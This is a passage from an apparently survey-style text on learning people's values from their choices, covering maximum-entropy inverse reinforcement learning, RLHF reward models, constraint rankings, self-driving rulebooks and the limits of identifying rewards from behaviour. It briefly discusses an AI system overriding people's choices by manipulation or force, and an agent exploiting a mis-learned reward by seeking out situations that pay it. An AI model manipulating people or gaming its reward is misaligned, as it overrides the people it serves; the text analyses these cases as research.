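Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and Z is the sum of the same quantity over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's probability rises exponentially with its reward. To fit the weights, the learner compares the expert's feature totals with the totals its current weights predict. It raises the weights of features whose totals are higher for the expert than predicted and lowers the others until the totals match.

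Ziebart and colleagues applied this to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a map of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route by 22 numbers, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of turns of each kind. On trips the model had not learned from, its most likely route matched an average of 79% of the driver's actual route by distance, compared with 72% for a model that always predicts the fastest route.

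This model treats a surprising choice as improbable rather than impossible, so contradictory evidence doesn't make the learner revise endlessly, as it does with constraint demotion. If nine employees in ten refuse an order to deceive, the learner settles on a weight for No-deceit about 2.2 higher than the weight for Obey. The learner still can't distinguish a lapse from a difference in values, and neither can the gradual learning algorithm.

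The maximum-entropy principle selects a distribution over paths, but it doesn't show that the inferred reward is the real one. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour. The next section examines this problem.

### Learning from comparisons

A learner can also infer a reward function from people's judgments about which of two options is better, an approach called *preference-based reward learning*. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some of these methods can replace IRL, because they also recover a reward function but use comparisons instead of recordings of behaviour.

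The usual link between rewards and judgments is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

The probability that a judgment favors one option over another depends only on the gap between their rewards. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward option a probability of about 0.73, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 0.99. The learner searches for the rewards that make the recorded judgments most probable.

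This formula underlies *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way of adjusting language models to what people want. People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a *reward model* to the comparisons, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is normally a large neural network, so nobody can read off a separate weight for lies or broken promises.

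When a judge compares two options, the preferred and rejected options correspond to the winner and loser in constraint demotion, and a learner could use the same data to build either a ranking or a reward function. The judge names the rejected option, whereas a learner watching people act has to guess what it was. But the judge doesn't bear the consequences of the choice, so someone who says it is better to stop for the stranger may still walk on when late for an appointment.

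### One formula in two fields

Linguists arrived at the maximum-entropy formula by a separate route. Goldwater and Johnson (2003), in *Learning OT Constraint Rankings Using a Maximum Entropy Model*, wanted a grammar that could learn from noisy data and cope with words that have more than one correct form. In their model, as in maximum-entropy IRL, the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of minus its weighted violations:

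P(option) = exp(−total weight of its violations) / Z

If an IRL learner uses violations as its features and gives each one a negative reward, the two formulas are identical. The Bradley-Terry formula is the same formula with only two options. According to Linglib, a library of formalised linguistics, the formula also appears in models of how speakers choose their words. The fields differ in what they count (violations in a word, miles on a road) and in whether a choice is a single step or a long sequence.

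With weights of 2 for a lie and 1 for a broken promise, a person who must do one or the other breaks the promise with probability exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−2)), or about 0.73. If the person must either lie or break three promises, the totals are 2 and 3, so the difference is again 1, and the person lies with probability 0.73.

| The alternative to one lie | Choice under the ranking | Choice under the weighting | Probability of lying in the maximum-entropy model |
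|---|---|---|---|
| One broken promise | Break it | Break it | 0.27 |
| Two broken promises | Break them | Either | 0.50 |
| Three broken promises | Break them | Lie | 0.73 |
| Five broken promises | Break them | Lie | 0.95 |

The gradual learning algorithm would also predict a broken promise 73% of the time in the first row if it placed No-deceit about 1.7 points above Keep-promises. But it would predict the same rate in every other row, because each of its predictions follows a strict ranking. To learn whether people rank or weigh their priorities, an observer can therefore check whether their choices shift as the number of smaller wrongs increases.

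In the maximum-entropy model, the ratio of the weights shows how many broken promises are as bad as a lie, and their size shows how consistently people act on that judgment. Weights of 10 and 5 have the same ratio as 2 and 1, but with the larger weights the model predicts that people will make the better choice in the first row more than 99% of the time.

Goldwater and Johnson tested the model on Wolof, a West African language, using five constraints and 36 words, each with one correct form. It learned weights of 33.89, 17.00, 10.00, 3.53 and 0.41, in the same order that the gradual learner found, and was wrong 0.07% of the time on average. Weights spaced this steeply imitate a strict ranking, even though the researchers had not specified that the data came from one. On Finnish words with two acceptable forms, the model did about as well as the gradual learner. In one group of words, for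 instance, the more common form made up 70.7% of the data and 69.4% of the model's output.

A strong argument for using weights to *describe* a community is that a learner using weights will come close to matching a community that ranks its priorities strictly. If the community weighs its priorities instead, no ranking is correct. But the match only holds for the numbers of violations that occur in practice. If the community would refuse to tell one lie even to keep a million promises, a learner using weights that has seen at most three promises at stake could fit all its data perfectly and still get that case wrong.

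The maximum-entropy model also gives some probability to options that no ranking could select. Suppose the person could both lie and break the promise, although either alone would be enough. The model gives doing both a probability of about 0.09, against 0.67 for breaking the promise alone and 0.24 for lying alone. *Learning Prevents MaxEnt from Giving Probability to Harmonically Bounded Candidates* treats this as a major difference from most other constraint-based grammars and argues that learning limits it. A little probability on pointless wrongs is realistic when predicting people, but an agent that has learned the weights doesn't have to copy it. The agent can always take the option with the lowest total instead of choosing at random.

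### Rulebooks for self-driving cars

Engineers have used priorities among rules to control real vehicles. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a system from nuTonomy, a self-driving car developer. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it. For a speed limit, the measure might be the time spent above the limit, and for harm to people, the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that it violates less.

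In one test, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres in front of the car, one in each lane, too close for it to stop. With a single rule against collisions, the car swerved into the opposite lane because that gave it more room to brake before the impact. Censi and colleagues then split the rule in two, and ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions caused by others. The car now stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving towards it on the wrong side. People who disagree with this decision can trace it to the order of those two rules.

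Unlike an Optimality Theory ranking, a rulebook doesn't have to order every pair of rules. Two rules can have equal rank, in which case designers may merge them into a weighted sum. They can also be *incomparable*, with no stated priority between them. Suppose a parked vehicle partly blocks the lane. The car can squeeze past inside its lane, or cross the line and leave more space. If keeping in lane and keeping clear of obstacles are incomparable, both manoeuvres rank above staying stuck but neither ranks above the other, so the manufacturer can choose either.

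Incomparable rules would suit the learner in the worked example, which had never seen anyone choose between breaking a promise and disobeying an order. A rulebook could rank No-harm above No-deceit and both above the other two rules, and leave those two incomparable. This would avoid the invented priorities that constraint demotion sometimes adds. However, a missing priority in a rulebook means that either choice is acceptable, whereas for the learner it means that the community's view is unknown. An agent that confuses these meanings will assume that either choice is acceptable when it doesn't know the community's view.

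An agent has to act even when its ranking of rules is incomplete. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) avoids this problem by sorting all the rules into classes of equal priority and ranking the classes in a complete order. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) uses the fact that designers can always extend a rulebook to a complete order without contradicting its existing preferences, and that the best policy under the complete order is also optimal under the original. A learner that fills the gaps arbitrarily in this way therefore never contradicts what it has already learned, though it may well contradict what people would have told it if it had asked.

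Wongpiromsarn, a computer scientist who also worked on the nuTonomy system, argues against weights in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal*, a news item about a February 2026 study. If engineers combine safety, legality and comfort into one score, the car can trade safety for the other two, and the score hides the trade-off. Giving safety a bigger weight makes the car more cautious but doesn't fix either problem. Making safety an absolute requirement doesn't work either, because a car that can't avoid every collision would have no acceptable option, whereas a ranking lets it choose the least bad one.

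Trade-offs are easier to see in some weightings than in others. Ziebart and colleagues converted their taxi drivers' weights into seconds of driving time, so anyone can see how many extra seconds a driver would accept to avoid a given kind of turn. A neural reward model offers no comparable way to read its trade-offs. Rankings also become harder to read as they grow. The nuTonomy cars used about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups.

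Neither rulebooks nor weights allow preferences to run in a circle, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. Advocates of rulebooks prove this for rankings, and it holds for weights because they put totals on a single scale. Unlike weights, a ranking also guarantees that no quantity of lower-ranked gains can justify violating a higher rule. Censi and colleagues point out that this allows a car to learn local habits, such as how much space to leave around obstacles, without putting safety at risk, even if someone tampers with the data. This protection depends on people having put the safety rules at the top by hand. Censi and colleagues mention that a system could learn some of the priorities from data, but their experiments compare rulebooks that people wrote.

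### Risk and long sequences of actions

Strict ranking works poorly when outcomes are uncertain, because almost every action carries some small risk of violating the most important rule. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses the example of a car approaching a group of pedestrians on the sidewalk at 15 metres per second. The car's first priority is to avoid collisions, and its second is to stay in its lane. Helping traffic flow and keeping passengers comfortable rank below both, but are not ranked against each other. The severity of a collision is the square of the speed at impact.

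| Car's plan | Chance of a collision | Severity if it happens | Lower rules violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | 0.1% | 225 | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | Traffic flow |
| Brake hard to a stop | 0 | None | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep speed, move over by a metre | 0 | None | Lane keeping |

Slowing down gently is riskier than driving on, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. If the car must minimise the expected severity of collisions before it considers anything else, it rejects the first two plans. It then rejects the fourth because of lane keeping, which leaves braking hard to a stop. The car would do this whenever people were walking on a sidewalk, so it would hardly get anywhere in a city.

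Wongpiromsarn addresses this by giving each rule a threshold and treating all risks below it as equally acceptable. If the threshold for collision risk is one in a thousand, driving on becomes the best plan. If it is zero, the best plan is to stop or move over, depending on how strict the lane-keeping threshold is. Judging plans by their worst case, with a threshold between 175 and 225, makes slowing down gently the best plan. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no plan is best in general.

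With thresholds, the ranking depends on numbers again. Somebody has to decide that one chance in a thousand is acceptable, which amounts to deciding how much danger a smooth journey is worth. A threshold is at least easier to find and argue about than one weight in a long sum. But extra safety below the threshold counts for nothing, so the car would accept ten times the risk, within that limit, for a slightly more comfortable ride. A weighting would still count the added risk.

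A moral threshold could similarly stop the ranking from requiring a thousand broken promises to prevent one bruised shin, because a bruise would fall below the level at which No-harm applies. But an agent could then cause a trivial bruise every day for its own convenience without violating the rule, unless the rule counted the bruises together.

Longer plans make these problems worse. Any two ways of spending a month will differ slightly in their risk of harm, so without thresholds an agent following a strict ranking would choose between them on that difference alone. Reward functions suit long sequences because the rewards of successive steps add up, which lets an agent plan one stage at a time. According to Wongpiromsarn, the existing planning methods for rulebooks need violations that add up in the same way, and they only handle expected values. The newer algorithm in *Risk-Aware Optimal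 Control with Rulebooks* can use other measures of risk. It applies the rules in order, and at each rule it keeps only the remaining policies that meet the threshold, or those that come closest if none do. It requires a known limit on how fast the risk can change from one policy to a similar one. An engineer may be able to supply that limit for braking distances, but nobody has yet supplied one for deceit.

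The table below compares the methods. All of them start from a supplied list of constraints or features, except preference-based learning with a neural network, which can form its own.

| Method | Takes in | Assumes | Produces | Can small breaches outweigh a large one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint demotion | Choices and the rejected options | One strict ranking | Layers of constraints | No |
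| Feature matching | Sequences of actions and a model of the world | Reward is a weighted sum of features | A policy about as good as the expert's | Yes |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Sequences of actions and a model of the world | Better paths are exponentially likelier | Weights and probabilities | Yes |
| Maximum-entropy grammar | Choices and the alternatives | Better options are exponentially likelier | Weights and probabilities | Yes |
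| Preference-based learning | Judgments about pairs | Bradley-Terry formula | A reward function | Yes |
| Rulebook | Rules and priorities, mostly written by people | Measurable violations | A partial order of outcomes | Only within a merged rule |

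## What observed choices cannot settle

An agent could learn to predict every choice a community's members make and still not know their priorities. One reason is that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) called this *degeneracy* in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the paper that introduced the problem to machine learning, and worked out which reward functions fit a given policy.

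A policy is optimal for a reward function if switching once to a different action, in any state, would never raise the total reward to come. Let V list the total reward that the policy can expect from each state. Let P_π hold the probabilities of moving to each next state under the policy, and P_a the same probabilities when the agent takes action a instead. The policy is optimal if, for every action a,

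(P_π − P_a)V ≥ 0

If every state has the same reward, V is the same in every state, so the left side is zero and any policy passes. Whether a woman stops for the injured stranger or walks on, her choice is consistent with caring about nothing, so by this test no choice of hers could prove that she cares about anything.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity in inferring a reward function from choices. Changing the function's units, or adding the same amount to every state, never changes a choice, so that ambiguity is harmless. Ambiguity matters more when two reward functions agree about every situation the observer has seen but would lead to different choices elsewhere.

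*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects that the constant reward makes the problem look worse than it is. In the maximum-entropy model, options with equal rewards are equally likely, so a learner that sees people help strangers nine times out of ten can reject a constant reward. But even in that model, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour alone determines rewards only up to a "state-dependent potential". Pick any number h for each state, and replace each reward r with

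r + γ × (expected h of the next state) − (h of the current state)

where γ is the discount factor. Behaviour stays the same, because whatever an action gains by leading to a state with a high h is lost again on leaving that state.

For example, if γ is 1, and h is −1 while a person has a promise still to keep and 0 otherwise, the two columns of rewards below produce the same behaviour.

| | Breaking a promise is bad | Owing a promise is a burden |
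|---|---|---|
| Make a promise | 0 | −1 |
| Keep it | 0 | +1 |
| Break it | −1 | 0 |
| Total for making and keeping it | 0 | 0 |
| Total for making and breaking it | −1 | −1 |

Suppose an agent has learned the "burden" rewards and meets a colleague who never turns up and always asks to rearrange, so the promise stays open. The agent earns +1 each time it goes to the meeting place, which gives it a reason to seek out more colleagues like this one. An agent with the "breaking is bad" rewards gains nothing from them. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of IRL and its counterpart in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) point out that reward functions that fit equally well can predict different behaviour when the effects of actions change.

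Researchers have to add an assumption to get a single answer. Economists often assume they know the reward of one action in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly, but its rewards will be wrong and its predictions for new situations may be too.

A ranking learner with four known constraints has only 24 rankings to consider, and none of them corresponds to caring about nothing. Like the economists' assumption, the list of constraints excludes most explanations in advance, and the choices may not reveal that the list is wrong.

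### Separating values from mistakes

Suppose a man has promised a friend to keep a secret. The friend's sister asks him about it while the friend is in the room, and he lies to her. He may rank promises above honesty, or he may rank honesty higher and have given in to pressure.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that any behaviour allows rival explanations like these. They split an explanation into a reward function, which represents the person's values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions and contains all of the person's biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

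All of the following explain why the man lied.

| What he values | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Promises above honesty | He does what his values recommend |
| Honesty above promises | He gives in when a friend puts pressure on him |
| Nothing | He lies in this situation whatever his values are |
| Whatever he in fact does | He takes the action he values most at that moment |
| Anything except what he in fact does | He takes the action he values least at that moment |
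| Breaking rules, and promises most of all | He does the opposite of what his values recommend |

Most people would dismiss the last four as contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that scientists' normal preference for simple explanations doesn't rule them out. They measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of the man's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of what he does. The explanations on which he values nothing, values whatever he does, or values anything else need only that description and a few extra lines of code, so they are among the simplest available.

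Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but have not proved, that the explanation most people would accept is much longer, because it has to specify human weaknesses in detail. It would have to include, for example, that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and that the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They don't need this conjecture to show that simplicity fails to separate a set of values from its opposite. Reversing both the values and the planner adds only a couple of minus signs to the program, so if the first explanation in the table is simple, the last one is about as simple.

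More observation wouldn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking the man why he lied wouldn't help either, because his answer is more behaviour, and he may be protecting the secret. Looking inside his head might help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want her opponent, Bob, to win and have concluded from his confident play that he will. Someone who could read her decision procedure could tell which, if they knew what each step represented.

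People nevertheless distinguish weakness from conviction all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which they didn't get from observation alone. These assumptions vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Miller (1984), who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An agent that borrows its assumptions about human weakness from one culture could therefore misread the priorities of another.

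An agent can still learn from choices despite the theorem, but it needs at least one assumption that the choices don't supply. Constraint demotion, for example, assumes that people choose optimally, and maximum-entropy IRL assumes that they err at random.

### Learning how people err

A learner could try to work out from data how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 2019 attempt that starts with a planner that makes only random errors, then adjusts it to fit someone who errs systematically. It assumes that people are still fairly close to rational. That assumption excludes the man who does the opposite of what he values, but it may not exclude the man who gives in to his friend, or the one who really does put promises first.

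Another way is to study people whose goal is already known. Rawat and Rust describe how Anderson and colleagues (2025) inferred what professional tennis players believe about their serves. The researchers could assume that a player wants to win the game, so choices that didn't fit the odds were evidence about the player's beliefs. A learner could build a model of human error from cases like this and apply it where the goal is unknown. But someone who misjudges a serve may make different mistakes when a manager asks them to lie. To collect examples of moral mistakes, researchers would first have to decide which choices were mistakes, which is what the learner was supposed to find out.

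An agent can learn from people's mistakes if it knows how people make them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning how to act. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks to zero, it can identify the best action in each state but not the person's ranking of the others, because the person soon stops choosing those and leaves little evidence about them. If the person instead keeps choosing inferior options but comes to choose better ones exponentially more often, as in the maximum-entropy model, the observer can infer the options' relative values from how often the person chooses each one.

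If a community always chooses the best way to resolve a conflict, an observer may never learn which way is second best. An agent needs to know this when the best way is unavailable.

### Conflicts that never arise

Nobody in the earlier worked example had to choose between keeping a promise and obeying an order, so those two constraints remained tied. Choices can also leave priorities unclear when people face many conflicts but the relevant features always occur together. For example, if every lie that employees refused to tell would also have cost a client money, more refusals of that kind would not show whether they would refuse a harmless lie.

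*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves more generally that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves the reward function ambiguous if some of the features that matter never vary separately in the behaviour possible there.

People also have some control over which conflicts they face. Someone who could not bear to lie for an employer may avoid jobs where that could happen, and a community that dreads a particular conflict may set up its institutions to prevent it. The conflicts people care most about could then be among the rarest in the data.

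Amin and Singh propose observing the same agent in several environments to solve this problem. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x, and sometimes crosses a square y on the way. An observer can't tell from this whether the agent values y. By moving the walls, an experimenter finds that y is rewarding, and then that the agent prefers y to x when y is at most four steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

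An experimenter who can design any environment needs few of them. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between having that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent finds the two options equally attractive. The experimenter can test many states at once in one environment, so the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

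Gambles would not work well for measuring strictly ranked moral constraints. If avoiding harm outranks everything else, a person will accept a certain lie or a certain broken promise over any gamble that includes a chance of harm, however small. The method would then value both almost as highly as the best state, and wouldn't show which the person thinks is worse. Choices between pairs of constraints would work better. Five well-chosen pairs are always enough to rank four constraints.

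Those conflicts are difficult to arrange. Amin and Singh tested a more limited experimenter, who could only build walls, on simulated grids of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged at least one square's value by more than 5 on average. An experimenter can rebuild a maze for a simulated agent, but can't injure strangers to see who stops to help. People may also behave differently if they realise a conflict is staged.

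The method assumes that the agent acts optimally and has the same reward function in every environment. Rawat and Rust report that Cao and colleagues (2021) proved two environments are enough if actions have sufficiently different effects in them, but this proof also requires a known model of how rewards lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to a person whose mistakes follow a pattern, such as a man who gives in to every friend in every environment.

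### What the person saw and believed

The woman who walks past the stranger may not know that he is hurt. Suppose that harm weighs 5 for her and a broken promise weighs 1, but she thinks there is only one chance in ten that he needs help. The expected harm of walking on is then 0.5, which is less than the weight of a broken promise, so she keeps her appointment. A learner that assumes she knew about the injury will wrongly conclude that harm weighs less for her than a broken promise. She may also not have known that she could call an ambulance and still be on time.

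In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have picked up the wrong can. A learner that already knows Ben hates anchovies can infer that he made a mistake. Background knowledge can settle such cases, but the learner has to get it from somewhere.

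Economists often assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. An agent that relied on it would attribute the woman's choice to her values even if she had misjudged the situation.

People may also know about a consideration without thinking of it when they choose. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with people who demonstrate a task to a robot but pay more attention to some features than to others. The robot points out the neglected features and asks for more demonstrations. When it combines the two sets of demonstrations, it allows for different degrees of care in each but assumes that the person's values stayed the same. That assumption is less safe for moral choices, because asking a shop assistant "have you thought about the customer?" may change what the assistant cares about as well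 as what the assistant notices.

Knowing a person's goal and seeing every result wouldn't always be enough to work out what they believe. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease, correctly predicts the effects of both on ordinary patients, and always picks the one it expects to work better. Then it has to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two different beliefs about how blood pressure, treatment and disease interact fit everything the system has done so far, but they lead to opposite treatments. Bellot and colleagues also proved that an observer can't work out from behaviour alone how much harm such a system thinks its decisions might do, or how fair it thinks they are. Their results concern AI systems, but the reasoning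 would apply to any person who chooses by predicting what causes what. This makes it harder for a learner to decide whether people thought they were breaking No-harm.

### Fear, habit and silence

An employee who obeys an order to deceive a client may believe in obedience or fear losing the job. If most employees obey such orders out of fear, a learner will still rank Obey above No-deceit, and observing more of them will only make it more certain of that ranking.

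Armstrong and Mindermann analyse a similar case, in which an AI system overrides a person's choices by manipulation or force. Three accounts fit what the person then does. The person may be acting rationally on values that apply only under coercion. The coercion may have overridden the person's choices and happened to steer them towards what the person already valued. Or the person's values may be unchanged, and the coercion produced behaviour that conflicts with them. Most people would accept the third account, but the behaviour fits the other two equally well.

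Adding a constraint such as "protect your livelihood" would let a ranking learner represent fear. The employee's choice would then show that livelihood came before honesty, but not whether the employee stands by that priority or is ashamed of it. An observer could compare how employees respond to managers who can dismiss them and to managers who can't. If they obey only the managers who can dismiss them, fear is the likelier explanation, assuming they don't simply respect powerful managers more.

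A similar comparison can separate concern for others from private interest. A cook who clears the counter may like a clear counter or may be doing it for a colleague. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give each person a private reward function and an altruism level, λ. With two people, each one's total reward is

own private reward + λ × the other person's private reward

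In larger groups, λ multiplies the others' average private reward. A selfish person has a λ of 0, someone who cares about others as much as themselves has a λ of 1, and a spiteful person has a negative λ. A cook who likes a clear counter will keep clearing it even if the next colleague doesn't mind clutter, but a cook who cleared it out of kindness will stop.

Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that, under their model, an observer who sees each person in two sufficiently different groups can find everyone's λ exactly, and everyone's private rewards up to a constant. They simulated games with three players from a pool of four. With the same amount of data, their best method's error in estimating λ was 0.024 when the data came from all four possible groups and 0.352 when it came from only one (random guessing would score 1). They also simulated a kitchen with three slightly spiteful chefs, and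 used the private rewards they had inferred to build a partner that could be as altruistic as they wanted. When they used a rival method with data from only one pair of chefs, making the partner more altruistic didn't help the chef it worked with, and sometimes did harm.

The model assumes that people know one another's private rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. Colleagues who know each other well may come close to knowing what the others want, but most people treat their family better than strangers. The simulated agents also followed the model by design. With real employees, the model could misclassify fear as kindness, because a frightened employee also gives the manager what the manager wants.

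Even when nobody is under pressure, people's values are hard to infer from their choices, because they may act from habit or convenience. A cashier who always gives the right change may be honest, or may just hand over whatever the till displays. The truth is often the easiest thing to say, so a record of truthful answers may be little evidence that the speakers value honesty. An observer learns more when telling the truth puts the speaker at a disadvantage, but such occasions are rarer. Even then, the speaker may be acting from a habit that they adopted on principle years ago.

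Decisions not to act are the hardest to observe. Suppose 1,000 employees receive an order to mislead a client, 900 quietly ignore it, and 100 send the misleading email. A learner trained only on the emails will have 100 examples of obedience and none of refusal. It will rank Obey above No-deceit even though nine in ten employees did the reverse, and adding emails from more companies will repeat the error. Correcting it would require data on who received the order as well as who acted on it.

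### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx notes that people have values they never get a chance to show, and argues that an AI system could infer such values from others, because people value many things as means to other things. For example, de Font-Reaulx has never met any cousin the president of France may have, but is confident that such a cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because the cousin presumably values other things, such as staying healthy.

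On this account, an outcome's value is its value in itself plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about. Suppose Miriam thinks a vaccination would cut her risk of flu from 20% to 5%, and having flu is worth −100 to her. Being vaccinated is then worth 15 to her, even if she gets nothing else out of it. Somebody who sees Miriam get vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid flu, whereas a standard inverse reinforcement learning system might conclude that she finds vaccinations rewarding.

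This could help with conflicts that never arise. If a community values both promises and obedience because they help people to work together, an agent could predict which one its members would give up by asking which breach would do more damage to their work. It could also infer that they would object to a new kind of deception that none of them has met. But the agent would need to know what people believe about causes and effects, which is hard to learn from behaviour. If people value keeping promises for its own sake, there is no deeper value to infer. Reasoning back from an action to a deeper value also raises the earlier problem of motives, since Miriam may have been vaccinated because her employer required it.

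De Font-Reaulx gives a philosophical argument, supported by research on how brains compute value, but doesn't test a working system. He also leaves open what an agent should do about values that rest on false beliefs. If a man values smoking only because he thinks it is harmless, an agent that has correctly learned his values still has to decide whether to help him smoke.

### Acting when several answers fit

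*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) says that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the observed choices and treat it as the real one. The paper instead proposes considering all the reward functions that fit and taking the course of action whose worst case is least bad. An agent that doesn't know whether people put promises or orders first could look for an action that respects both. If there is none, it could break the promise or disobey the order, whichever would matter less if it had guessed wrong.

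This kind of caution works only when the list of possible reward functions is fairly short. If the agent considers every possible planner, every reward function fits the observed choices, including the reverse of each one. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that whatever policy the agent follows, the loss under some reward function will be at least half the greatest possible loss. So before an agent can hedge between promises and orders, somebody has to give it grounds for ruling out that people want the opposite of what they usually choose.

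## Simulated agents that learn constraints and values

In a simulation, researchers choose the artificial agents' values themselves, so they can measure how much of those values a learner recovers from the agents' behavior. They can't do this with real people, because they have no list of the community's true priorities to check the learner's answer against. However, the simulated agents behave as the researchers imagined people would, and some of the scores below depend heavily on this.

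### Rules inferred from detours

If an observer knows an agent's destination and the shortest route there, a detour suggests a rule against something on that route. Scobee and Sastry used this idea for a method of *inverse constraint learning* in 2020. Their learner starts with a full model of the task, including the reward for completing it, and looks for the set of prohibitions that best explains the recorded paths. It could find only absolute prohibitions, and only where actions have predictable results. Malik and colleagues extended the approach to continuous actions in 2021.

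Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, replaced the prohibitions with penalties and allowed actions to have unintended results. For each feature of a step, such as the square entered, the direction of travel or the colour of the square, their learner subtracts a penalty from the known reward. It fits the penalties with the maximum-entropy method from the Pittsburgh taxi study.

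The tests used a grid of 81 squares. The agent lost 4 points for a straight step and 50 for breaking a rule, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. One move in ten failed and went in a random direction. With up to 100 demonstrations, the learner reproduced the demonstrators' paths closely and seldom inferred rules that didn't exist. On the grid that Scobee and Sastry had used, it did about as well as their method. After 50 demonstrations on one grid, it adapted faster to a rearranged grid and earned more reward there than a learner starting from nothing.

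Glazier and colleagues counted the rules a learner invented but not the ones it missed. They considered missed rules a misleading measure because no recording can reveal a forbidden square in a corner that no sensible route crosses. Similarly, a moral conflict that never arises can't show up in a community's decisions. Counting only invented rules is a reasonable way to compare methods, but a learner that found no rules at all would get a perfect score. It would do badly on their other measure, which was how well the learner reproduced the paths.

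The penalty was 50 for a violation and 4 for a step, so a demonstrator would break a rule only to save more than 12 straight steps, which can't happen often on so small a grid. These "soft" rules were therefore close to absolute, and we can't learn much from the results about rules that people break fairly often.

The larger obstacle to learning morals this way is that the learner must know what the demonstrator would have done without the rule. This is easy to work out for someone crossing a grid, but for the shop assistant who told a customer about a defect, the learner would need to know that, apart from the rule, the assistant wanted to keep quiet. Glazier and colleagues leave learning with an unknown reward to future work.

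An agent that has learned some penalties must still decide how much weight to give them against its goal. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021), an earlier and longer version of this work, compares two ways of combining a policy that ignores the rules with one that follows them. The obvious way is a weighted average of the two policies. The other comes from a psychological model in which attention switches between the goal and the rules, and preferences build up until the agent decides.

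Averaging and the attention model differ when a compromise is available. Suppose the goal-seeking policy would choose three actions with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the rule-following policy with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. People tend to favour the middle action in such cases. A weighted average gives it a probability of 1/3 whatever the weights are, and one of the other actions always gets at least as much, so averaging can never make the compromise the most likely choice. The attention model can do so. On 100 random grids, it also reached the goal in fewer steps and broke fewer rules than averaging did. But no people took part, and the demonstrators on those grids were programs following the best possible policy, so the claim that the trade-offs are human-like rests on the model's record in psychology. The researchers were still planning experiments with people.

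### What a value means and how much it counts

Unlike a rule against blue squares, a value such as safety or comfort needs interpretation, and people who agree on what it means may still disagree about how much it matters. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore have their learner acquire the *value grounding*, which is what each value means in a given setting, separately from the *value system*, which is the relative importance a person gives to the values.

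One example is a driver for whom efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability. The grounding measures efficiency by travel time and sustainability by fuel use, both as negative numbers because less of each is better.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total with weights 2 and 1 |
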